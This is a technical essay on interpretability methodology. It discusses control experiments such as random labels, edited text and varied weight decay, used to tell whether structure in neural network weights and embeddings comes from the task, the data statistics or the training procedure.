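The weights along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated, so the weight covariance has the same eigenvectors as the input covariance at every step. Its eigenvalues, however, keep changing. With input variances of 4 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight variances in units of $s^2/N$ are:

| Steps | Where input variance is 4 | Where input variance is 1 | Ratio |
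|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1 to 3.1 |
| At convergence | 0.25 | 1 | 1 to 4 |

Early in training, the weights are largest where the inputs vary most, because those directions learn fastest. After six steps the two variances are nearly equal, so no direction stands out and the eigenvectors are almost impossible to measure. By the end, the weights are smallest where the inputs vary most, because a direction with large inputs needs only a small weight to have the same effect on the output. An analyst who compares a trained network with a control at a different stage of training could therefore find almost any ratio.

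These are variances across repeated draws of the labels, and a single run gives only one vector $w$. A layer with many outputs, each with its own random labels, has one such vector per row, so the pattern can also appear within a single matrix.

If the labels are instead real, with $y=w^*\cdot x$ for some true weights $w^*$, each component of $w_t$ is $1-(1-\mu\lambda)^t$ times the true one. After one step, the model has 40% of the true weight in the first direction and 10% in the second, so the inputs still strongly affect the weights. At convergence, the weights are exactly $w^*$, regardless of the input variances. Any label noise adds a random-label component, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. With 1,000 examples and $s=1$, the standard deviations of this component at convergence are about 0.016 in the first direction and 0.032 in the second.

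### Alignment in neural networks

There is no such formula for a network with hidden layers, but the result about directions still holds for the first layer. The theorem by Maennel and colleagues assumes that the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, the labels are random, and the distribution of the first layer's initial weights is unchanged by rotation. Under these assumptions, the first-layer weight vectors have mean zero at every step of training, and their covariance is aligned with the input covariance, meaning that every eigenvector of the input covariance is also an eigenvector of theirs. The theorem also applies to a convolutional first layer if its image patches are independent and don't overlap.

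The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose every input is reflected along one eigenvector of the input covariance, so that its component in that direction changes sign. This doesn't change the distribution of the inputs or of the initial weights, and random labels are as unrelated to the reflected inputs as to the originals. The first layer uses the inputs only through their dot products with its weights, which stay the same when both inputs and weights are reflected. The reflected training run is therefore exactly as likely as the original. Any correlation between the weights' components in this direction and in another eigenvector's direction would change sign in the reflected run, so it must be zero. Real labels usually break this argument, because reflecting the inputs changes which inputs go with which label.

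The training rule must also treat all directions alike, which ordinary weight decay does but an L1 penalty doesn't. Maennel and colleagues list Adam among the optimisers that the proof covers, but this seems to be a mistake, since Adam rescales each weight separately and so depends on the choice of coordinates. For networks trained with Adam, it is safer to measure the alignment than to assume it.

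The theorem doesn't give the eigenvalues. In the experiments, weight variance typically rose and then fell as input variance increased, though it could also only rise or only fall. Maennel and colleagues suggest, without proof, that high-variance directions learn faster, but that training limits any direction that would otherwise dominate. The linear formula also gives a rise and then a fall. After six steps, the weight variance is about 0.27 in a direction where the input variance is 2, and lower where it is 1 or 4.

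To test for alignment in real networks, they use a misalignment score. If $v_1,\dots,v_d$ are the eigenvectors of the input covariance and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the weight vectors, the score is

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^d\left(\sqrt{(v_i^\top\Sigma_w v_i)(v_i^\top\Sigma_w^{-1}v_i)}-1\right).$$

A term is zero when $v_i$ is also an eigenvector of $\Sigma_w$. Suppose the weights have variances of 4 and 1 in two perpendicular directions. If the eigenvectors of the input covariance lie along these directions, the products under the roots are $4\times\frac14$ and $1\times1$, so the score is 0. If the eigenvectors are 45 degrees away, both products are $2.5\times0.625$, each root is 1.25, and the score is 0.5. A weight covariance with nearly equal variances would score close to 0 against any set of directions, so a low score means little without a comparison.

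Maennel and colleagues trained a small network with 256 first-layer filters on CIFAR-10, where each filter sees a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Throughout training, the misalignment score for the eigenvectors of the patches stayed very small compared with the score for randomly chosen perpendicular directions, with both random and real labels. Their explanation for the result with real labels is that a patch of nine pixels contains almost no information about what a photograph shows. That explanation wouldn't apply to a fully connected first layer, which sees the whole image.

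If first-layer filters match the principal components of image patches, the match probably comes from the photographs, not from the classes the network learned. The pattern is hard to spot by eye because it is a property of the whole set of filters and isn't obvious in individual ones.

Estimating the eigenvectors of trained weights reliably can take many networks. Maennel and colleagues compared two groups of 30 networks trained on random labels. The strongest eigenvectors of the two groups' weights had a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the similarity was only 0.81 for the tenth eigenvectors and 0.60 for the eleventh. A single network with a few dozen filters would give even less reliable estimates.

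### Structure from the inputs can be useful

In the same study, networks that had first trained on random labels often learned a second set of labels faster than networks that started from scratch. For example, VGG16, a standard image classifier, trained on 20,000 photographs with random labels from five classes and then learned 25,000 new photographs faster, whether the new labels were real or random. With 50 random classes and somewhat different settings, it learned more slowly. In both cases, its final accuracy on unseen photographs was lower than without the first stage.

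The covariance of the weights seems to explain much of the speedup. In a small convolutional network, Maennel and colleagues replaced the first-layer filters with random draws from a normal distribution with the same covariance, and the network learned almost as fast. They could also build filters directly from the eigenvectors of each layer's inputs, without training on random labels. The next table gives accuracy on unseen photographs for a network with three convolutional layers of 16 filters, after training on real labels.

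| Initial filters | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 31% | 53% |
| Filters from training on random labels | 39% | 57% |
| The 16 eigenvectors with the most variance | 40% | 56% |
| The 16 eigenvectors with the least variance | 15% | 44% |

The weights in the third row come from the inputs alone, yet they help the network learn a real task faster. This doesn't show that the finished network still depends on them.

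The results for larger networks are harder to interpret. All the ResNet18 networks learned ImageNet faster after training on random labels, but these were the networks whose weights Maennel and colleagues didn't rescale, so larger weights might explain the speedup. In one of their two sets of ImageNet experiments, no other architecture benefited.

When the first stage slowed later learning, the cause was probably in the later layers. Neurons there had come to respond to fewer images, and many stopped responding at all once the labels changed. Widening the layers reduced the problem. A difference in the later layers between networks trained on random and real labels is therefore weaker evidence for the task than it looks. It can arise because memorising arbitrary labels changes those layers differently from learning a rule, whatever the rule is.

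### A target with an unintended part

Random labels replace the whole target, but removing only one part of it is sometimes more informative. Compressed computation, a small model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, shows this. It has 50 ReLU neurons and is trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, only a few of which are nonzero at once. If it succeeded, it would be an example of computation in superposition, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons.

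The model seemed to succeed. With 50 neurons, the obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. If an active input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6, so ignoring half of the functions gives an average of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained model reached an error of about 0.06, and its weights treated all 100 functions alike.

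But the neurons had a second job. The model first turned its inputs into random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried these around the neurons and added them to the output. Random directions overlap slightly, so each input leaked into the other outputs, and the neurons had to correct this. In effect, their target was

$$y_i=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_i)+\sum_j M_{ij}x_j,$$

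where $M$ is a mixing matrix whose off-diagonal entries are typically about 0.03 in size.

The control keeps the neurons, the inputs and the ReLU functions, but sets the mixing matrix $M$ to zero. The trained model then does no better than the obvious strategy. When $M$ is small, the error falls almost in proportion to its size. Replacing $M$ with random numbers gives similar behaviour, and if these are symmetric, like the original $M$, the errors are almost identical to the original model's.

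Braun and colleagues had favoured another possible explanation, that the residual connection might only help training find a good solution, which would then work without it. To test this, researchers trained a model with the mixing matrix, then removed the matrix and continued training. The error immediately rose to at least the level of the obvious strategy. The model's weights also lie mostly in the 50 or so directions in which $M$ has positive eigenvalues, which is further evidence that the mixing matrix shaped them.

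Adding the mixing matrix to the target makes the model more accurate, probably because of the linear part of ReLU. ReLU$(x)$ equals $x/2+|x|/2$, and the $x/2$ term requires equal output in all 100 directions, but 50 neurons can cover only about half of them. The mixing matrix increases the required output in some directions and reduces it in others. The neurons cover the directions that require the most output, which leaves a smaller error in the rest. How the trained model works is still only partly understood.

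The structure in these weights does depend on the task, but it comes from a part of the target that nobody meant to include. Training on random labels would not have revealed this, because it would have removed the ReLU functions and the mixing matrix together. A target that is a sum of several terms therefore needs a separate control for each term.

### The same target with a different loss

A more recent version of the model does seem to compute in superposition. It has no residual connection, so there is no mixing matrix, and its target is just the 100 ReLU functions. With squared error as the loss, training still finds the obvious strategy. With the fourth power of the error, or any other exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, training finds a solution that computes all 100 functions about equally well.

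Raising errors to a higher power penalises large errors more. Suppose a model can have errors of 1 and 0 on two functions, or errors of 0.8 on both. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so the model does better by ignoring one function. The average fourth power of the error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so the model does better by sharing the error between the functions.

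The resulting weights have a simple structure. Each input connects to five to seven neurons with a weight of about 0.34, and to the others with a small negative weight. When the researchers moved one input's activity onto the neurons belonging to another, the model produced the output for the second input. A network built from three numbers and a list of which neurons belong to which input has a loss only 13% higher than the trained model's. A network built from a hand-designed list does about as well, so the particular assignment of neurons seems arbitrary.

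The earlier control therefore shows only that, without the mixing matrix, 50 neurons don't learn to compute 100 functions under squared error. The inputs and correct outputs are the same under either loss, so the difference in results comes from the training procedure. A control that changes the target should keep the loss the same, because otherwise either change could cause a difference in the results.

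### Structure shared across tasks

If networks trained on many different tasks all have the same structure, no single one of those tasks is necessary for it. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed over 1,200 models and report in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same architecture converge to shared low-dimensional subspaces of weights "regardless of initialization, task, or domain".

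For each layer, the method stacks the weights of many models, subtracts an average, and finds the few directions that account for most of the variance. It then rebuilds a model using only those directions to test whether the model still works. The largest experiment used 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B. An adapter is a small low-rank change to a pretrained model that fits it to a new task. Adapters for nine tasks not used to find the directions averaged 73.7 in their original form, on a measure of overlap with reference answers. They averaged 72.3 when rebuilt from directions found in 450 other adapters, and 55.8 when the directions came from only 50.

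So the adapters do share directions. But they also share a pretrained model, as do several of the other collections.

| Models | Starting weights |
|---|---|
| 500 adapters for Mistral-7B | The same pretrained model |
| Adapters for Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator | The same pretrained model |
| 50 LLaMA3-8B and 8 Flan-T5 language models | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
| About 500 vision transformers | Public models, not filtered; many may have a common ancestor |
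| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | Mostly random, but a few fine-tuned |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | Random and independent |
| 20 generators of 3D shapes | Random and independent |

A common starting point can create a shared subspace by itself. The weights of model $m$ are $W_0+\Delta_m$, where $W_0$ is the pretrained matrix and $\Delta_m$ is the change from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes a typical weight by 5%, $W_0$ accounts for about 99.8% of the total squared weight, and the models will share its main directions whatever they learned afterwards. Subtracting the average matrix across models would remove $W_0$. But the simplest version of Kaushik and colleagues' method subtracts only one average per column, taken over all rows and models, which leaves most of $W_0$ in place.

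Fine-tuned models also inherit the order of their neurons. In networks trained independently, the 17th neuron of one has no particular relation to the 17th neuron of another, so their matrices could differ greatly even if the networks computed the same function.

The adapters don't contain $W_0$, so their shared directions need a different explanation. One possible cause is the update rule from the first section, which adds multiples of a layer's inputs to its weights. Those inputs come from the same pretrained model for every adapter, and they may vary in similar directions whatever the task. Kaushik and colleagues also note that the same low-rank change can be written as a product of two matrices in many ways, so the pattern they find in the stored matrices may not be present in the change itself.

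The claim that initialisation doesn't matter therefore rests mainly on the networks trained from scratch. The nine ResNet-50s were trained on very different datasets, including photographs, medical scans, faces and house numbers. Five of them averaged 81.0% accuracy. When rebuilt from directions found in the other models, they scored 77.9% if the directions kept 80% of the variance and 56.7% if the directions kept 60%.

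However, these directions describe single kernels, not whole layers. A kernel is the small grid of weights that links one input channel to one output channel. In a standard ResNet-50, 36 of the 53 convolutional layers have kernels with a single weight, which can't be compressed. Most of the larger kernels here are 3 by 3, so the subspace lies in a space of only nine dimensions. If these kernels varied equally in all nine, keeping 80% of the variance would require eight dimensions. Fewer could be enough if the kernels tend to be smooth, which they may well be because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. Maennel and colleagues' alignment result predicts something similar for the first layer, even with random labels. The StyleGAN2 results also come from single kernels.

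The analysis of 3D shape generators avoids this problem because it used whole matrices. But rebuilding the generators from the directions it found raised their average error from 0.051 to 0.087, even though those directions kept 95% of the variance. Each rebuilt model in the published examples was also used to find the directions, so the examples are a weak test of whether the directions are shared.

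Kaushik and colleagues present their theory as conditional motivation for the method, not as a proof of universality, and leave experiments that isolate individual causes to future work. There is good evidence that fine-tuned versions of one model can share a compact description, which is useful for storing them. The evidence that independent networks converge on the same subspace is much weaker.

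Training on random labels would help explain the strongest result. New adapters for Mistral-7B could be trained on the same texts with shuffled answers, to measure how much of their variance lies in the subspace found from the real tasks. If the share is as large as for adapters trained on held-out tasks, the subspace probably comes from the pretrained model, the texts and the training method. If it is clearly smaller, the real tasks have something in common that the weights reflect.

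## Separating task from data statistics in language models

Random labels are a much less informative control for a language model, because its targets are the words of its own training text. Shuffling those words would also destroy the inputs. An experimenter could keep the inputs and assign a random target to every position, but the network would then learn none of the abilities it normally gains from predicting words, from grammar to arithmetic. If a structure disappeared, the experimenter couldn't tell which of those abilities had produced it.

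The statistics of the text are part of a language model's training task. If arranging the months in a circle lowers the prediction loss, then strictly speaking the circle comes from the task. People who find such a circle usually want to know whether it serves a particular ability, such as working out which month comes six months after August, or only helps the model predict words. Researchers can investigate this by training a simpler model on the same text, editing the text, or testing the ability directly.

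### Why months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues start from how often words occur near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ be the overall probability of word $i$. They define

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

which is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 2/3 when they do so twice as often.

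Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec give each word a vector. They behave roughly as if they chose these vectors so that the dot product of any two matches the corresponding entry in $M$. With $d$ dimensions, the best choice uses the $d$ eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. Each of a word's $d$ coordinates is the word's entry in one of these eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

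If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, each row of the months' part of $M$ is the row above it moved along by one place. Such a matrix is circulant, and its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves, or Fourier modes, whatever numbers it contains. Four seasons are enough to show how a circle follows. With invented numbers, and in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, let

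$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0\\0&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 1.8 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 0.2 |

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.8 gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average removes it. The two with eigenvalue 1 space the seasons evenly around a circle in calendar order, with winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71). The remaining eigenvector moves winter and summer up by 0.22 and spring and autumn down by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. This structure comes from fitting the embeddings to a table of counts, with no task that required adding seasons.

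Symmetry guarantees that the patterns are waves, but it doesn't guarantee that the circle is the strongest. Suppose opposite seasons had an entry of 0.4 and neighbouring ones had 0. The circle's eigenvalue would fall to 0.6 and the alternating pattern's would rise to 1.4, so the most visible structure would put winter and summer on one side and spring and autumn on the other. In real text, months co-occur less the further apart they are in the year, which makes the slowest wave, the circle, the strongest.

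### Simpler models trained on the same text

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings computed from English Wikipedia and with the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. The months form a circle in both, and historical years form an open curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence that doesn't wrap around. In a smaller Wikipedia sample, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* finds that the interval between months accounts for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence. The predicted and actual positions have an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels are shuffled.

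Irregularities in the text also produce irregularities in the geometry, as one would expect if the text were the cause. "May" sits off the circle of months in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. Gemma shows the same distortion when given only the month's name, but the distortion fades through the layers if the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers unusually heavily.

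A different training objective gives the same result. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer trained only to report which words had already appeared in a passage. Its representations of the months still formed a circle in calendar order, apparently as a by-product of compressing the vocabulary into fewer dimensions.

Word embeddings can't answer questions, so the circle can form without the ability to do date arithmetic. The comparison is less informative when a language model has a structure that a simple model lacks. The language model may have learned the ability in question, or only statistics that the simple model can't represent, such as patterns across long stretches of text.

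### Removing the months' co-occurrences

To test whether text statistics cause the circle, Karkada and colleagues edited the table of co-occurrence counts. For every pair of months they set $P_{ij}=P_iP_j$, which makes the entry in $M$ zero, and then recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They describe the test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but they did not edit the text itself.

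The months still formed a circle in the right order because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the months' positions can be recovered from their relations to such words. When Karkada and colleagues reduced the vocabulary to the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months formed a circle even with the month pairs set to zero. They did not form one when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

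Their theory explains why the edit has so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow with the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 entries. Limiting the number of dimensions also reduces the edit's effect, because it keeps the patterns that many words share. With as many dimensions as words, the embeddings could reproduce the zeros.

If a language model retrained without those sentences still had the circle, the text could still be responsible, because the deletion leaves most of the seasonal information in place. A better edit would replace every month name with a month drawn at random, which also breaks the link with "ski" and "beach". If the circle still appeared, text statistics about months could not explain it. A milder edit could make two particular months co-occur more often, and the theory predicts that their vectors would move closer together.

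### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026) extends the argument from cycles to any group of symmetries, meaning a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. If these transformations leave the co-occurrence table unchanged, the embeddings must consist of functions specific to that group. Sines and cosines are the simplest example. The paper tests the theory on the months, chords, and objects in the night sky.

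The chord data came from 371 chorales by Bach. Two operations in music theory turn the 24 major and minor chords into one another. One shifts a chord up or down in pitch, and the other turns it upside down, which exchanges major and minor. A table that is exactly symmetric under both has only 19 free values, yet it accounts for 82% of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to 82%, so the earlier formula for $\hat p$ gives 1/2001, or 0.0005. The strongest pattern in the embeddings was the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys, and it matched the prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The same arrangement appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

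For the sky, the transformations are rotations of a sphere, and the predicted functions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines. The simplest three are the coordinates of a point on the sphere. Earlier researchers had found that language models prompted about which stars are near each other represent the stars on a sphere. In Mistral Large 2, the stars' positions matched the real sky with a cosine similarity of 0.92, and more complex harmonics followed in the predicted order. Five of the seven models showed this order.

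The evidence from text is weaker for the sky. Embeddings computed from four stargazing guides reached a similarity of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled positions. But these guides were chosen from 24 astronomy books because their word statistics correlated with positions in the sky, which favours a match. In a simulation, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind was enough to reach the language model's similarity, so text statistics are a plausible source of the sphere. However, the theorems cover word embeddings, not the activations of large models.

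### Number embeddings in edited text

Language models' embeddings of numbers are also periodic. If we treat each coordinate of a model's embeddings for 0 to 999 as a signal running along the number line, its spectrum has peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these peaks in every language-trained model they examined, including simple word embeddings. They even found them in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

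A peak doesn't mean that the embeddings separate numbers by their last digit. For $N$ numbers and a period $T$ that divides $N$, Fu and colleagues prove that the total power at that period and its harmonics is

$$\Phi_T=\frac{N}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_r$ is the average embedding of the numbers that leave remainder $r$, and $\mu$ is the average of them all. The formula contains the distances between the groups' averages but not the spread within each group.

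Suppose an embedding puts each number on a line at 5 times its last digit plus 0.03 times the number formed by its other digits, so that 247 is at 35 + 0.72. Numbers ending in 7 then lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 between 40 and 43, so a classifier can easily tell them apart. Changing the 0.03 to 31 does not change the power at period 10. But numbers ending in 7 now stretch from 35 to 3,104 and those ending in 8 from 40 to 3,109, so a linear classifier can do little better than guess.

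This also happens in practice. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained linear probes to predict each number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe for a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, had a stronger peak at period 10, but its probe scored close to 0.

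They then retrained the transformer under different restrictions. Some altered the text, and others only limited which tokens the model could see together.

| Restriction | What the model can still learn from | Last-digit score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | Surrounding words and a few other numbers | 77 |
| At most 1 number visible | Surrounding words | 45 |
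| Only 2 tokens visible together | Immediate neighbours | 41 |
| Sequences of numbers swapped between documents | Other numbers in the sequence | 29 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | How common each number is | About 0 |

The spectral peaks survived every restriction, including the last. The frequencies of the numbers are therefore enough to produce them, so the peaks are not evidence of numerical ability. The separation by last digit requires more than frequencies, but much of it doesn't require arithmetic. A model whose input contains only one number at a time never receives a sum written in digits, yet it scored 45 for the last digit and 86 for telling odd from even. The rest of the original score depends on several numbers appearing together, which could be in sums but could equally be in dates, lists and prices.

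Two simple word-embedding methods trained on the same text scored 27 and 29. They fully reproduced the peaks but only about a third of the separation. The remaining two thirds should not be credited to arithmetic, because the transformer given one number at a time also beat both methods. Adding residual connections raised the LSTM's score to 39, so architecture matters too.

### Models trained only on addition

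Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on nothing but addition problems, so there were no text statistics to learn from. When the problems used numbers of up to nine digits, the embeddings almost perfectly separated numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. This happened because the models split numbers into three-digit tokens. To add 600 and 700 within a longer sum, a model must write 300 and carry 1, so each output token is a sum that wraps around at 1,000.

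When every number and sum fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around, and the separation didn't appear. One of these models still learned to solve sums it hadn't seen, so that ability doesn't require the structure. Training on base-15 addition instead produced embeddings that separated remainders by 3, 5 and 15. This is a changed-target control of the kind described in the previous section, and it is good evidence that the structure in the addition models depends on the task.

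Separation by last digit can come from addition in one model and largely from ordinary text in another, and an analyst can't tell which from the finished embeddings alone.

### Testing date arithmetic separately

A language model can have circular representations without being able to do modular addition. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), GPT-2 has circular representations of weekdays and months but gets only trivial accuracy on questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral and Llama models also have these representations, but they get trivial accuracy on modular addition written with plain numbers.

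Even when a model has both the circle and the ability, the ability may not depend on the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it answers 82% of the month questions correctly, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. Its months and weekdays lie on circles, so it might answer by rotating around them.

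The model seems to answer questions about months using ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching, which copies part of a network's activity from one prompt into another. When they copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the month question into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month.

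The model represented 3 and 15 differently, although both stand for March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months. Even on questions that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, patching recovered the correct sum in 63% of cases. Many of the errors therefore arose when the model converted the sum back to a month.

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle where the addition takes place. It was present at the month's name throughout the network, but at the question's final word, where the model combines the two inputs in layer 18, probes couldn't reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25. The search covered only the five strongest directions in the activity, so it could have missed a weak circle, but the patching results don't have that limitation.

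These findings come from one model and from questions that involve adding. Feucht and colleagues didn't study questions about earlier months or about the interval between two months. They also didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February, and the circle could be involved in that step.

### Using inherited structure

A structure that comes from the text can still be useful. Karkada and colleagues argue that representations matter because models exploit their geometry, and they cite Feucht and colleagues' study as an example. That study supports their claim for the periodic representations of numbers, but not for the circle of months.

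Llama-3.1-8B does addition with features that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to these features. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. Probes trained on plain addition could also steer the model's answers about months, but only when the intervention was ten times the features' normal size.

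The shortest of these periods are the ones that appear in the frequencies of numbers in text, so the model's addition plausibly uses structure that ordinary text helped create. But Llama's training text also contained arithmetic, and nobody has retrained the model without it, so it is unknown how much ordinary text and arithmetic each contributed.

Fu and colleagues tried to measure the benefit more directly. They further trained two transformers on addition: the one trained on ordinary text and the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. The first learned much faster. This would be expected if inherited structure helps, but random replacement destroys everything a model could learn about numbers, including their sizes and typical contexts. A fairer test would remove only the separation by last digit from the ordinary model's embeddings and measure how quickly the model learned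 to add.

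## Changing the optimiser and the regularisation

Retraining on random labels leaves the training procedure unchanged, so a structure that still forms could come from the inputs or from the procedure. To test the procedure, researchers need to change it and keep the data and targets the same:

1. Keep the data, targets and architecture, and if possible the initial weights and the order of the examples.
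2. Change one setting, such as the weight decay, and try several values.
3. Train every network to the same performance on the task, and report any setting that makes this impossible.
4. Compute $T$ for each network, using a measure that ignores the overall size of the weights, since decay changes that directly.
5. Repeat with new random seeds, and compare the change in $T$ with the variation between seeds.

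If $T$ changes with the optimiser or regularisation setting while performance stays the same, the task doesn't require that much structure, and the training procedure is at least partly responsible for it.

Changing the optimiser usually means changing the learning rate too, because each optimiser works best at its own rate. It is safer to test several learning rates with each. Optimisers that perform equally on one measure can also differ on another. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, with Muon, a newer optimiser that some developers of frontier models now use. Muon often reaches a lower pretraining loss for the same compute, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models do better after fine-tuning.

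### How weight decay limits rank

For weight decay, the update rule from the first section leads directly to a limit on rank. Applying the rule $n$ times gives

$$W_T=(1-2\mu\lambda)^n\,W_{T-n}-\mu\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-2\mu\lambda)^{j-1}G_{T-j},$$

where $G_t$ is the average of $\delta x^\top$ over the $B$ examples in batch $t$. The influence of the old matrix $W_{T-n}$ fades exponentially. In a fully connected layer, each example adds a rank of at most one, so the last $n$ updates together have a rank of at most $nB$. If the overall size of the weights has settled, the trained matrix is within a fraction $(1-2\mu\lambda)^n$ of a matrix with that rank.

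Suppose each step shrinks the weights by 5%, so $2\mu\lambda=0.05$, and each batch has 4 examples. Since $0.95^{90}$ is just under 0.01, only the last 90 updates matter at a tolerance of 1%, and the rank is at most about 360. Weaker decay soon makes the limit useless:

| Shrinkage per step | Updates that matter | Limit on rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 360 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 1,836 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 18,412 |

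A layer of width 1,000 can't have a rank above 1,000, so the limits in the last two rows don't restrict it further. The limit is also much weaker in convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to many patches of each image. An image of 32 by 32 pixels can have about 1,000 patches, and each can add up to one to the rank, so a limit of 360 becomes roughly 370,000.

This limit does not depend on the targets, so it is the same for random labels. Where it is tight enough to explain a low rank, the low rank is not evidence about the task. The directions that survive still depend on the error signals.

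Galanti and colleagues prove a similar limit that allows for some change in the size of the weights. They assume that the ratio of the weights' sizes at successive steps tends to 1, which they checked in several networks. The limit can be very loose. For their own demonstration, which used a network of width 10,000 and a shrinkage of 0.0016 per step, the formula limits the rank to about 7,100 at a tolerance of 30%. At a tolerance of 1%, the limit would be about 19,900, more than the network's width.

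### Varying the decay in practice

The experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the size of the limit is. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 many times, varying one of batch size, learning rate and weight decay while holding the other two fixed. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay all lowered the average rank, as the derivation predicts. Without weight decay, batch size hardly affected the rank. The same pattern appeared in VGG-16, MLPs and a small vision transformer.

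One set of runs used settings at which every network fitted its training data perfectly. Smaller batches still gave a lower rank, so differences in training accuracy can't explain the change. The networks trained with smaller batches also did better on new images, but this doesn't show that low rank was responsible, because small batches may help for other reasons.

Chen and colleagues prove a much stronger result, but from much stronger assumptions. Their network has two layers and a single output, the loss is squared error, and training has brought the gradient of every possible batch, including the decay term, close to zero. If two batches differ in one example and both gradients are exactly zero, the two examples that differ must contribute the same matrix to the gradient. This holds for every pair of examples, so they all contribute the same rank-one matrix, and the weight matrix must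 be a multiple of it. With ordinary weight decay, the weight matrix therefore has rank one. Their main result gives a rank of two because it allows for decay that varies between examples.

The exact version is too strong for most real networks. Each example contributes a column multiplied by its input $x^\top$, so two examples can contribute the same nonzero matrix only if their inputs are parallel. Real inputs usually aren't, so the shared matrix must be zero, and so must all the weights in that layer. The approximate version avoids this by requiring only that no batch gradient is larger than $\varepsilon$. The weights then lie within $2B\varepsilon/\lambda$ of some rank-one matrix, where $B$ is the batch size and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. But with batches of 16, gradients of size 1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, that distance is 320,000, so the bound excludes almost no weight matrices.

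The experiments are more informative. Chen and colleagues measured the stable rank of the weight matrix, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. On MNIST, it fell from 600 to about 1 as the strength of weight decay rose from 0.00001 to 1. On a dataset of house prices, it was close to 1 only at strengths of 0.1 and 1, and the matrix was almost full-rank at 0.01 and below. Heavy decay also raised the training error on house prices, so those networks differ in performance as well as rank. Chen and colleagues report better generalisation, but they mean a smaller gap between training and test error, which a network can also achieve by doing badly on both.

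The weight decay that developers typically use may be too weak to have much effect. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of language models' query-key matrices, which determine how strongly tokens attend to one another, but the default of 0.1 left them nearly full-rank. Weight decay would therefore be an unlikely explanation for a very low-rank query-key matrix in a similar model trained at the default.

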